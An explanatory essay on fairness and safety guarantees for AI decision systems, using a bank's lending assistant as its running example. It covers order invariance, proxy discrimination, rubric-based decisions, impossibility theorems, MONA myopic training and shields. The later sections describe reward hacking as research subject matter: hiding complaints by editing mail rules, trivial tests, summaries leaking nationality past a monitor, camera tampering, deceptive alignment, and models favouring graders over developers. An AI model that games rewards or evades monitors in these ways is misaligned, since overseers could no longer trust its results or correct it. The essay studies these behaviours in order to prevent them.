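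3. It arranges the other files by relevance, measured by attention weights computed without position numbers, and puts the most relevant file nearest.

Relevance depends on what the files contain, not on their order. Wang and colleagues prove, layer by layer, that the output is therefore the same for every order. They tested PINE on judging which of two responses is better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's overall accuracy rose from 76.0% with shuffled responses to 77.4% with PINE, and its accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 78.9% to 87.6%. One of the eight models in the main comparison, Qwen-1.5-72B, lost about a point overall. In a question-answering task, PINE gained 1.2 points with 10 documents and lost 2.0 with 20. Running time was about twice normal for two responses and eight times normal for 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimized their code.

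The proof assumes that no two files tie for relevance. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoToR* that computers often store these weights in a 16-bit format too coarse to separate close values, so ties occur and the original order can decide them. Their alternative sorts the files once by a fixed rule, such as the alphabetical order of their tokens, and keeps that order throughout. It needs less computation than PINE and gives the same result for every input order. For loan decisions, however, an alphabetical rule could be worse than a random order. If each file begins with the applicant's name, the name determines the file's position, and any remaining position bias becomes a bias for or against particular names.

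Rounding also affects methods that involve no sorting, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, prove order invariance for a retrained model with a mask and position numbers similar to those of Set-Based Prompting. In practice, they had to run the model at 32-bit precision to get this invariance, and they saw no inconsistencies at that precision. Retraining also improved accuracy. On a set of science questions, the ordinary Gemma 2B model scored 55.2% on average over all orders and 23.7% on the worst order for each question. The comparable Set-LLM scored 57.8% in every order. Across five models and four tests, with some additional training, Set-LLM beat the ordinary version in 18 of 20 comparisons with random orders.

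The loss of capability is clearer when a model ranks many items. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) introduces InvariRank, which scores each of 25 candidate films or books from the user's history and the candidate's own description. Other candidates cannot influence the score, so this is the shared scoring function yᵢ = g(xᵢ) inside a language model. On film recommendations with a Llama model, ranking quality (where 1 is perfect) was 0.817, against 0.849 for a model trained the same way without the restriction. The largest drop was from 0.462 to 0.417, on books with a Mistral model. Bito and colleagues suggest that isolating the candidates may discard useful comparisons.

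### Hidden attributes and their proxies

The obvious way to stop a name or an ethnic group from affecting a decision is to remove it from the input. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness through unawareness, which counts a procedure as fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. An architecture can guarantee unawareness whatever parameters the model learns, since a model cannot use a field it never receives, but other fields may carry the same information.

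Suppose a bank has had 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and the two groups were equally likely to repay. Its loan officers were prejudiced and approved 90% of group A and 50% of group B, whatever the applicant's postcode. The bank deletes group membership from every file and trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the postcode alone.

| Postcode | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Past approval rate |
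|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 82% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 58% |

The model learns the two rates in the last column. If the bank approves everyone whose predicted rate exceeds 70%, it approves all applicants from the north and none from the south. The approval rate is then 80% for group A and 20% for group B. This gap of 60 points, from a model that cannot see the group, is wider than the 40-point gap under prejudiced officers who could.

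*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) had already rejected blindness to group membership as a definition of fairness, because other data can encode the missing attribute. It instead proposed individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity that is specific to the task and open to public debate. The measure might count two loan applicants as similar if they are equally likely to repay, wherever they live. It may have to take group membership into account, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups.

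Kusner and colleagues' own proposal, counterfactual fairness, asks what the decision would have been had the same person belonged to another group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other observed facts and Ŷₐ the decision the person would have received if A had been a. The decision procedure is counterfactually fair if, for every decision y and every alternative group a′,

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a).

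Both sides describe a person who actually belongs to group a and has the facts x. The right side uses a causal model to change the group and everything that follows from it. If landlords in the north turn away members of group B, some applicants would have had different postcodes if they had belonged to group A, so the postcode model is counterfactually unfair. Changing only the group in an applicant's file would not reveal this, because the postcode would stay the same.

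Kusner and colleagues also show that a procedure is counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that the protected attribute does not causally affect. This guarantee is structural because it holds however the procedure combines those facts, but it assumes that the designer has drawn the causal diagram correctly. Using only those facts can also make decisions much less accurate, since group membership may affect schooling, income, savings and address, which are most of what a lender wants to know.

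Irrelevant features are even harder to hide in free text, because an applicant's first language, place of worship or former school may appear anywhere in a letter. In one loan experiment, nationality influenced the decision through a summary.

### Letting a fixed rubric decide

One response is to let the language model read the file but not make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) test this design in *When Names Change Verdicts*, using a framework called ICE-Guard. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including lending, hiring and medicine. Each has two versions that differ in one supposedly irrelevant respect. A demographic swap changes a name or a stated group, an authority swap changes the prestige of a source, and a framing swap restates a fact, for example by giving 95% survival as 5% mortality. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two versions lead to different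 decisions.

Eleven models deciding freely had average flip rates of 2.2% for demographic swaps, 5.8% for authority and 5.0% for framing. Each model answered only about 300 of the 3,000 cases in this part of the study, so the figures for individual models are rough. Basu and Chakraborty also found a flip rate of about 5% after trivial edits, such as changed punctuation or a synonym. The demographic average is below that baseline and the other two are close to it. Investment advice is the clear exception, with flip rates of 22.6% for authority and 20.4% for framing.

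Whether the figure for authority shows bias depends on what counts as irrelevant. In one case, a "strong buy" rating comes either from a leading analyst at JP Morgan or from a retail investor's blog. The company's accounts are the same in both versions, but a careful human adviser might also give the analyst's opinion more weight. The figure for demographics may understate the bias. In 200 cases built from the real records behind the COMPAS dispute, changing the name or race flipped 7.5% of GPT-5.2's decisions.

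In the two-stage design, a model extracts a few facts into fixed fields and a short program applies a rubric to them. For lending, good credit earns two points, stable employment and low debt relative to income earn one point each, and the program approves anyone with at least two points. If e(x) is the set of fields extracted from file x and r is the rubric, the decision is r(e(x)). If x′ is the same file with the name swapped and e(x) = e(x′), both files get the same decision. Any prejudice the model has learned can therefore affect the decision only by changing the fields.

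The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the extraction step, which is a labelling function. An applicant might have fair credit, steady freelance work and little debt. If the model records the employment as "stable", the score is 2 and the program approves the loan. If changing the applicant's name leads the model to record the same work as "unstable", the score is 1 and the program refuses. An applicant with good credit would get the loan either way, because the credit record alone earns two points. So a biased extraction may have no effect on the decision, or a small difference in one field may reverse it.

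The results varied widely from model to model:

| Model | Flip rate when the model decides | Flip rate when the rubric decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Kimi-K2.5 had no flips in 473 cases under the rubric. Its earlier rate was close to the 5% baseline, so the rubric may have removed random variation as much as bias. Basu and Chakraborty think inconsistent extraction probably caused GPT-5.2's increase. Chance may also have contributed, since the 3.7% is only 11 flips in 300 cases.

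Differences between hiring and university admissions support the view that extraction is decisive. In hiring, authority swaps flipped 10.9% of decisions when models decided freely and none under the rubric. In admissions, the rubric raised the rate from 0.9% to 12.2% for authority and from zero to 16.3% for framing. The admissions form includes a judgement of how well the applicant fits the programme, which prestige and phrasing can influence more easily than the years of experience recorded on the hiring form.

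A low flip rate also does not mean the decisions are good, and the study did not test whether the rubrics' decisions were better or worse than the models' own. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that fixed rules cannot handle cases their designers did not foresee.

Wording can matter far more than these flip rates suggest. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) define verdict stability as the requirement that a model's decisions stay the same when only morally irrelevant features of a situation change. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant with a developing leak. Each scenario had five levels of severity and five wordings of each level, and each model faced every version 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the measured action by up to 99 percentage points, whereas chance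 typically changes a rate measured over 100 runs by no more than about five points. The 99-point change is the most extreme case from three invented dilemmas, though, and does not describe a typical decision.

No architectural fix comparable to Set-Based Prompting exists for wording. A designer can list all six orders of three files and prove that the output is the same for each, but nobody can list every paraphrase of a loan application, and deciding whether two texts mean the same thing takes judgement. A two-stage system's decision is independent of wording only to the extent that its extractor produces the same output from different wordings of the same facts.

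### Training a model to ignore demographic cues

The alternative is to train for invariance. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations without references to people. They then used reinforcement learning, which favours responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. This made the responses more helpful but also more dependent on the race and gender mentioned in the prompt. That dependence grew partly because the reward model tended to give an identical response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

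Their most successful remedy works on pairs of prompts, x and x′, that differ only in the person's race or gender. Let y and y′ be the model's responses, r the reward model's score and τ a rule that swaps the demographic words in a response. Training then discourages large values of

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

If x is about a woman and x′ about a man, the first term compares the average score of the advice given about the woman with that of the advice given about the man, rewritten to refer to a woman. Both scores in each term use the same prompt, so any tendency of the reward model to score one prompt higher than the other cancels out. Harmless differences in phrasing are penalized only if they affect the score.

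Three AI judges rated the resulting model's open-ended answers as the most even-handed of the five versions tested, and the model kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But Demir and colleagues report that all their methods slowed the growth of bias without preventing it. Another method, which matched the model's word-by-word predictions for the two prompts, did well on yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers. A bank that tested only approvals and refusals could miss a difference in the advice its assistant gives.

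Training has an advantage over hiding because a model that never sees a feature cannot use it when it is relevant. A person's sex, for example, is irrelevant to most loan questions but matters to some medical ones. Demir and colleagues sorted their prompt pairs by whether the demographic difference should change the answer, and applied the penalty only where it should not. They describe these labels as contestable. The finished model's structure also does not guarantee that its answers will stay the same where they should.

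### Fairness criteria that cannot hold together

Even perfect extraction would leave a conflict between criteria of fairness. Suppose a bank wants its default warnings to be equally reliable for both groups. It also wants the share of future defaulters it flags, and the share of people it wrongly flags among those who would repay, to be the same in each group. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that these goals conflict when the groups default at different rates.

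Let p be a group's default rate, v the share of warnings that prove correct, and m the share of defaulters that the system misses. The share of reliable borrowers who receive a false warning is then

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

For example, a system might screen 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, with default rates of 20% in group A and 40% in group B. In both groups, 60% of its warnings are correct and it catches 60% of defaulters. In group A, it catches 120 of 200 defaulters and issues 200 warnings, so 80 of the 800 reliable borrowers, or 10%, receive a false warning. In group B, it catches 240 of 400 defaulters and issues 400 warnings, so 160 of the 600 reliable borrowers, or about 27%, receive a false warning. When default rates differ but warnings are equally accurate and catch the same share of defaulters in both groups, the rates of false warnings among reliable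 borrowers must differ, unless the warnings are never wrong or the system catches no defaulters.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration requires that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 default, and likewise for every other score. Suppose also that the two groups have the same average score s among people who default and the same average score t among people who repay. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its default rate p, so ps + (1 − p)t = p, which rearranges to t = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − s). If p differs between the groups, both can satisfy this equation only when s = 1 and t = 0, that is, when the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

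In the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe defended its scores as equally predictive for Black and white defendants, while ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups, no program that made errors could have fully met both standards. The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, so they do not show whether the difference in rates reflects conduct, policing or earlier discrimination.

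These results are arithmetic facts about any set of predictions, so no architecture can avoid them. A designer can build in one criterion by giving up another, but even that may require information that unawareness removes. The usual way to equalize false warnings is to set a separate cutoff for each group, which requires data on each applicant's group.

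## Limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to plan

Some wrongs consist of several actions that benefit the agent only in combination. Suppose a bank scores its lending assistant each month by how few complaints reach the managers, and the assistant can edit the rules that sort incoming mail. In January it could write a rule that sends complaints to a folder nobody reads. Writing the rule takes time away from applicants and lowers the January score by 1, but it raises the score by 3 in each of the next eleven months, for a net gain of 32 points over the year.

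Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward, so what an agent learns depends on how much later reward the training credits to each action. Write rᵢ for the reward at step i, T for the last step, and γ for a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary training and myopic training then choose the action at step i by different objectives:

*Ordinary:* maximize E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T]

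*Myopic:* maximize E[rᵢ]

The myopic objective is the ordinary one with γ = 0. If each step is a month and γ is close to 1, ordinary training reinforces the mail rule and myopic training discourages it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it multi-step when it requires at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. They expect multi-step reward hacking to be harder to detect than a single bad action, because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones or lead into situations that people do not understand.

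Myopia on its own would also discourage useful groundwork. An assistant trained to maximize only this month's score has no incentive to ask an applicant for a document that will matter next month. The proposals that follow are meant to prevent tampering while preserving this kind of groundwork.

### Approval and the sealed room

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action an overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. The overseer may consider long-term consequences when rating an action, but the agent gains nothing from the consequences themselves. It therefore has no incentive to create a mail rule that looks pointless to the overseer, whatever the rule would later achieve.

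*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that combines a short planning horizon with physical isolation. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in rewards. It chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode only. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all the episode's rewards, so gaining power outside the room would not increase its reward.

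In the causal diagram of this arrangement, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximizes. But Cohen and colleagues warn that this does not ensure good behaviour, because the agent plans with a learned model of the world. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number a memory cell in the computer ends up holding. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does. The agent would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the cell.

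Their remedy is to make such beliefs improbable from the start. Each candidate model of the world starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode and β lies between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need extra memory. With β = 0.5, ten extra memory cells cut its initial weight by a factor of about a thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches one.

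The proof assumes that every harmful model accurate enough to remain a candidate needs more memory than the true one, that the true model is among the candidates, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also covers only the agent's long-run behaviour. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only informal arguments about how the agent behaves earlier. Nobody can build the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

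### How MONA assigns credit

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies Christiano's idea to agents that developers can train today. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, train the agent as follows:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a document or sending a message.
2. The environment returns an immediate reward, rᴵ, which is often zero until the task is finished.
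3. An overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and gives an approval reward, rᴬ, without observing what the action leads to.
4. Training reinforces the action by rᴵ + rᴬ and by no later reward.

The developers can carry out the last step by cutting the record of each run into one-action episodes before updating the network. Rewarding every action is not enough by itself. Developers often give feedback on individual actions, a practice called process supervision, but then train the agent to maximize the sum of the rewards, so an early action still gets credit for later rewards that it made easier to collect.

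Training discourages the mail rule if it looks less useful to the overseer than helping an applicant, even if the overseer does not recognize it as tampering. David Lindner, who helped develop the method, said in an interview that he expects most preparations for reward hacking to look strange to people even when they cannot tell what the preparations are for (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*).

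Farquhar and colleagues describe how MONA changes an agent's control incentives in Theorem 3.1. Let aᵢ be the action at step i and sᵢ the state it produces. When choosing aᵢ, a MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ and the rewards rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives over every state and reward from step i to the end.

The proof applies the path criterion for control incentives, which requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the score. In ordinary training every later reward is part of the score, and for each later step j there is a path

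aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ.

A MONA agent's score at step i consists of rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, and the action aᵢ affects it only through the paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect the score at step i.

The theorem's result for MONA is stronger than its other half, because only a missing path is conclusive. This result depends in particular on the assumption that no arrow runs from later events to the approval. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself.

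### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks that they designed to encourage multi-step reward hacking. The first two tasks have two steps each and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In both, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the program's score was mainly the share of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about counting items in a list, for example, it could test only the empty list and then write a program that always returns zero. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA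 model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

Trivial tests are also correct, so it is not obvious why MONA avoided them. When Filan raised this, Lindner answered that the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. In that version, myopic training would neither favour nor discourage trivial tests, so the outcome would depend on what the model tended to write at the start of training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary training creates an incentive to write trivial tests than that myopia is enough to produce good ones.

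The second task, on loan applications, is the experiment in which nationality influenced decisions through a summary. The model first summarized an application, while a monitor penalized any reference to nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone, earning 1 point for matching a recorded label and losing 1 for a mismatch. Farquhar and colleagues built prejudice into the labels. Whether an applicant's income exceeded expenses predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

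Ordinary training produced models that scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor, so the summary was leaking information about nationality. MONA models scored about 0.4. As a check, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary models' scores fell sharply, while the MONA models' scores hardly changed.

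This result does not guarantee that nationality has no effect on the decision. The second step was still rewarded according to the prejudiced labels, so training would reinforce its use of any trace of nationality in the summary. Myopia removed only the reward for putting a trace there. Filan suggested that a summary might contain one by accident, and Lindner guessed that the second step did not exploit such traces partly because the training was too weak.

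The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step that doesn't push one in. The designers want it to push in one box, after which a camera detects the box and ends the game. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes. To set the approval reward, Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy under a correct scoring rule, which penalizes a second box. They then used the expected future score from each position under that policy.

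An agent that looked one step ahead and relied on this approval pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, one-step agents failed at the task more often, but even with heavy noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without tampering. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps. In a separate test, an agent that always tampered at the start stopped after MONA training. In all these experiments, they computed the approval from the correct scoring rule, which designers of a real system would not have.

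In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the approver has to be learned. Heath trained two classifiers on sample moves, one to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability of tampering. The approval reward was the difference between the two estimates.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Tampers with the camera | Behaves as intended |
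|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original contrast, but they come from data the original team released, not from new training runs. The last row comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to tamper, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The low rate of intended behaviour could reflect a poor approver, too little training or both.

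### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who is unsure how useful a step is might try it out. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen model, which training no longer changed, make a decision from each summary, and they used the decision's score as the approval for the summary. Nationality began to influence the decisions again.

The approval now depends on an event that the summary affects, so the causal diagram has a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the agent's score. The first step therefore gained by passing nationality to the frozen model, just as it had gained under ordinary training by passing nationality to the model's own second step.

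Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe. The more approval depends on outcomes, the more tricks the agent can gain from.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Steps that the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
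| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Tricks that the predictor expects to succeed |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | Nudging the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| Watches the real outcome and works backwards from it | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

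The main experiments used the second source. Even with that source, an overseer has to imagine outcomes to some extent, and the researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that this may bring the problem back. In Filan's account of Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished work. If the overseer foresees that the book will sell well but not that it will sell as propaganda, they will approve the first step of a plan they would otherwise reject.

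Filan concludes that the danger lies in partial foresight, when an overseer correctly predicts the good result of a trick but does not see how it will come about. An overseer who does not foresee the payoff has no reason to reward the trick, and one who fully understands the trick will reject it. At the bank, a manager with partial foresight might approve the new mail rule because a reliable forecast shows complaints falling. Lindner considers such cases less likely than the other two, but agrees that a prediction market could produce them. An agent that delegates the work could also produce them, for example by setting up a company with a clear target, because the overseer can see what the company will aim for without seeing how it will get there.

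### Wrongs within a single step

Myopic training does not protect against bad actions that are rewarded immediately. In the programming task, some models wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, which takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalizing long programs. Lindner remarks that training chatbots on human ratings is already a kind of MONA, because developers usually optimize one response at a time. Chatbots trained this way still learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, which can please a user within a single reply.

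Much therefore depends on what counts as a step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not undo. Longer steps let the agent find better strategies but leave more room for reward hacking within each step. Even if each step were a single letter, the lending assistant could still use that letter to deceive an applicant or frighten one into borrowing. Preventing that requires other methods, such as objectives that exclude chosen causal paths.

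The agent can also influence the approver. Under Theorem 3.1, it still has a control incentive over rᵢᴬ, which it could raise by doing useful work or by making poor work look useful. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training can direct a model towards its grader. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented articles and textbooks with opposite claims.

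In one set of documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the developer's leadership prefers the longer way. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The measure, called the grader gap, is

how often the first copy writes compact loops − how often the second copy does.

The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows the developer. It tended to grow from early to late versions. Equivalent gaps between authorities other than graders stayed close to zero.

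Moral conduct showed the same dependence. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. Whether the model kept its promise depended on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded, much more so in the late version than in the early one. Højmark and colleagues studied training on capabilities rather than myopic training, so their results do not show how strong this tendency would be under MONA. But MONA also gives a model reason to learn what its grader rewards, and shortening the horizon does not remove that reason.

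### Long-range goals in a myopically trained system

The monotonic credit model could not reward late payment under any setting of its parameters. MONA does not rule out policies in this way. Some settings of the network's parameters would make the lending assistant write the mail rule, and nothing in the architecture blocks that action. The guarantee covers only why training strengthens an action, not what the finished policy does.

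Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix headed "No Guarantees". An agent may discover the first stage of a trick by accident, because that stage scores well for some other reason, and later learn to exploit it. They also show that a longer horizon can bring less reward. In a small example, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. They consider accidental discoveries much less dangerous than a search for tricks, but they cannot prove that myopic training excludes any particular class of tricks.

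A system may also have long-range goals before reinforcement learning begins. Language models, for example, first learn from human writing, which is full of plans. Farquhar and colleagues, crediting Ngo, accept that a model with an established character might pursue reward hacks that its training does not encourage. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more troubling case, in which a system with its own long-term goal behaves well during training to keep that goal from being changed. Such a system takes the same approved actions as a sincere one and earns the same rewards, so one-step training cannot separate the two.

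Lindner replies that such policies exist but that training doesn't tend to move towards them, because no single step earns more reward for being part of a plot. This argument is reasonable for a system that starts without such goals, but less reassuring for one that already has them. Carlsmith, who has studied whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, adds that training on short episodes can also encourage long-range goals if its purpose is to produce long-term optimization. MONA's approval rewards have this purpose, since they favour actions that help with the rest of the task.

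### Selection outside the training loop

Developers can also undo myopia without changing the objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it would not. They tested how well myopic training hides incentives, using a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

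| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the present round, but an agent that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A learner with γ = 0 values only the present round's reward, so it should defect, and the basic learning algorithm nearly always did. Cooperation here represents any investment in future reward, including harmful investments.

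Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its present reward, but large populations often came to cooperate because learners that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when the loop selected which to copy.

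Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. It estimates each move's value from the rewards that followed that move. An agent usually repeats its last move, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and defection mostly follows defection. If this were always so, cooperating would appear to earn 0 and defecting −½, and even a learner with γ = 0 would choose to cooperate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating around 80–90% of the time.

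A partial remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's investment goes to a different learner. This brought cooperation close to its original low level in most settings of the game. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

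The finding matters because developers often choose between trained models by their results. Suppose the bank trains twenty lending assistants with MONA and keeps the one with the fewest complaints after a year. If one of them has written the mail rule by chance, the bank will probably keep that one. The bank selected on a year of results even though every training step was myopic, so a guarantee based on myopia has to cover how developers select models as well as how they train them.

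### The overseer's judgement and its limits

MONA's structure determines which rewards can reinforce an action, but not which actions deserve approval. In most versions, that judgement comes from learning. In the programming task, the approver was a language model that favoured thorough tests without being instructed to, which may be why the tests were good. Heath's approver was a pair of trained classifiers. A human overseer's judgements do not come from machine learning, but an agent trained on them still ends up with learned values.

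Part of an approval is a factual forecast, such as whether asking for a payslip will speed up a loan decision. The rest is a judgement of what the task is for and which means are acceptable. A manager who thinks it fair to pressure hesitant applicants will approve letters that do so, and MONA will train the assistant to write them. A designer can avoid learned approval by writing the approval rule by hand, or by leaving approval out where a short-sighted agent is good enough. Both options limit what the agent can learn to do. MONA's rule that later outcomes earn no credit is the part that needs no learned values.

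This rule also reduces performance, and how much depends on how well the overseer can see ahead. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would expect after the agent's action, the agent picks the action that maximizes immediate reward plus approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is among its options. They also prove that the agent is optimal if approval is based on a perfect player's expectations. With human overseers, the agent can improve on what they would do but will not learn strategies whose value they cannot see.

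Their example of such a strategy is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan doubts that this is a good example, because Lee took the move seriously immediately and commentators soon began to understand it. Other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, make sense to people only after they have seen about ten more moves. Lindner is optimistic that overseers can train agents well beyond the overseers' own ability, because he often recognizes good research proposals that he would not have thought of.

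Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they judged that monitoring and correcting reward hacking was still enough. Their experiments also did not measure how much performance MONA loses when the reward is right. All three tasks had faulty rewards, so giving up some measured reward improved real performance. Filan proposed testing the loss directly by training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's estimate of each position, then seeing how far it can surpass the amateur.

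## Blocking forbidden actions with shields

Myopic training removes the reward for some wrongs but leaves every action available to the agent. A designer can instead make certain actions impossible, whatever they would achieve. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a moral version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which rights are side constraints that limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. A person may not violate someone's rights even to prevent several other violations, as they should if the goal were to minimize violations. Nozick left open whether a person may violate a side constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

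A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to breaking a formally stated rule, regardless of how much reward they would bring. A penalty in the agent's reward does not create this kind of side constraint, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If the lending assistant loses 10 points for threatening an applicant with legal action, it still gains from a threat that brings in 11.

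A simple filter can enforce some rules, such as a ban on threats of legal action, because it only has to recognize the threats and block them. Other rules require foresight, because the last chance to prevent a violation comes well before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

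### Computing a shield

Their method produces the shield before the agent starts to learn:

1. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For the lending assistant, the rule could be G(refusal sent → file reviewed). Software converts the rule into a small machine that follows a run and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule.
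2. The designer writes an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified model with finitely many states. It must include everything relevant to the rule that the real environment could do.
3. Software combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. At each step, the environment makes any move that the abstraction permits and the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the run never reaches an error state.
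4. The software works backwards from the error states. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can force the run into an error state or a state already marked. It repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the agent can always keep the rule.
5. While the agent runs, the shield allows only those actions after which the run is certain to stay in the winning region.

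The real environment is usually indifferent to the agent. Treating it as an opponent makes the shield cover the worst case.

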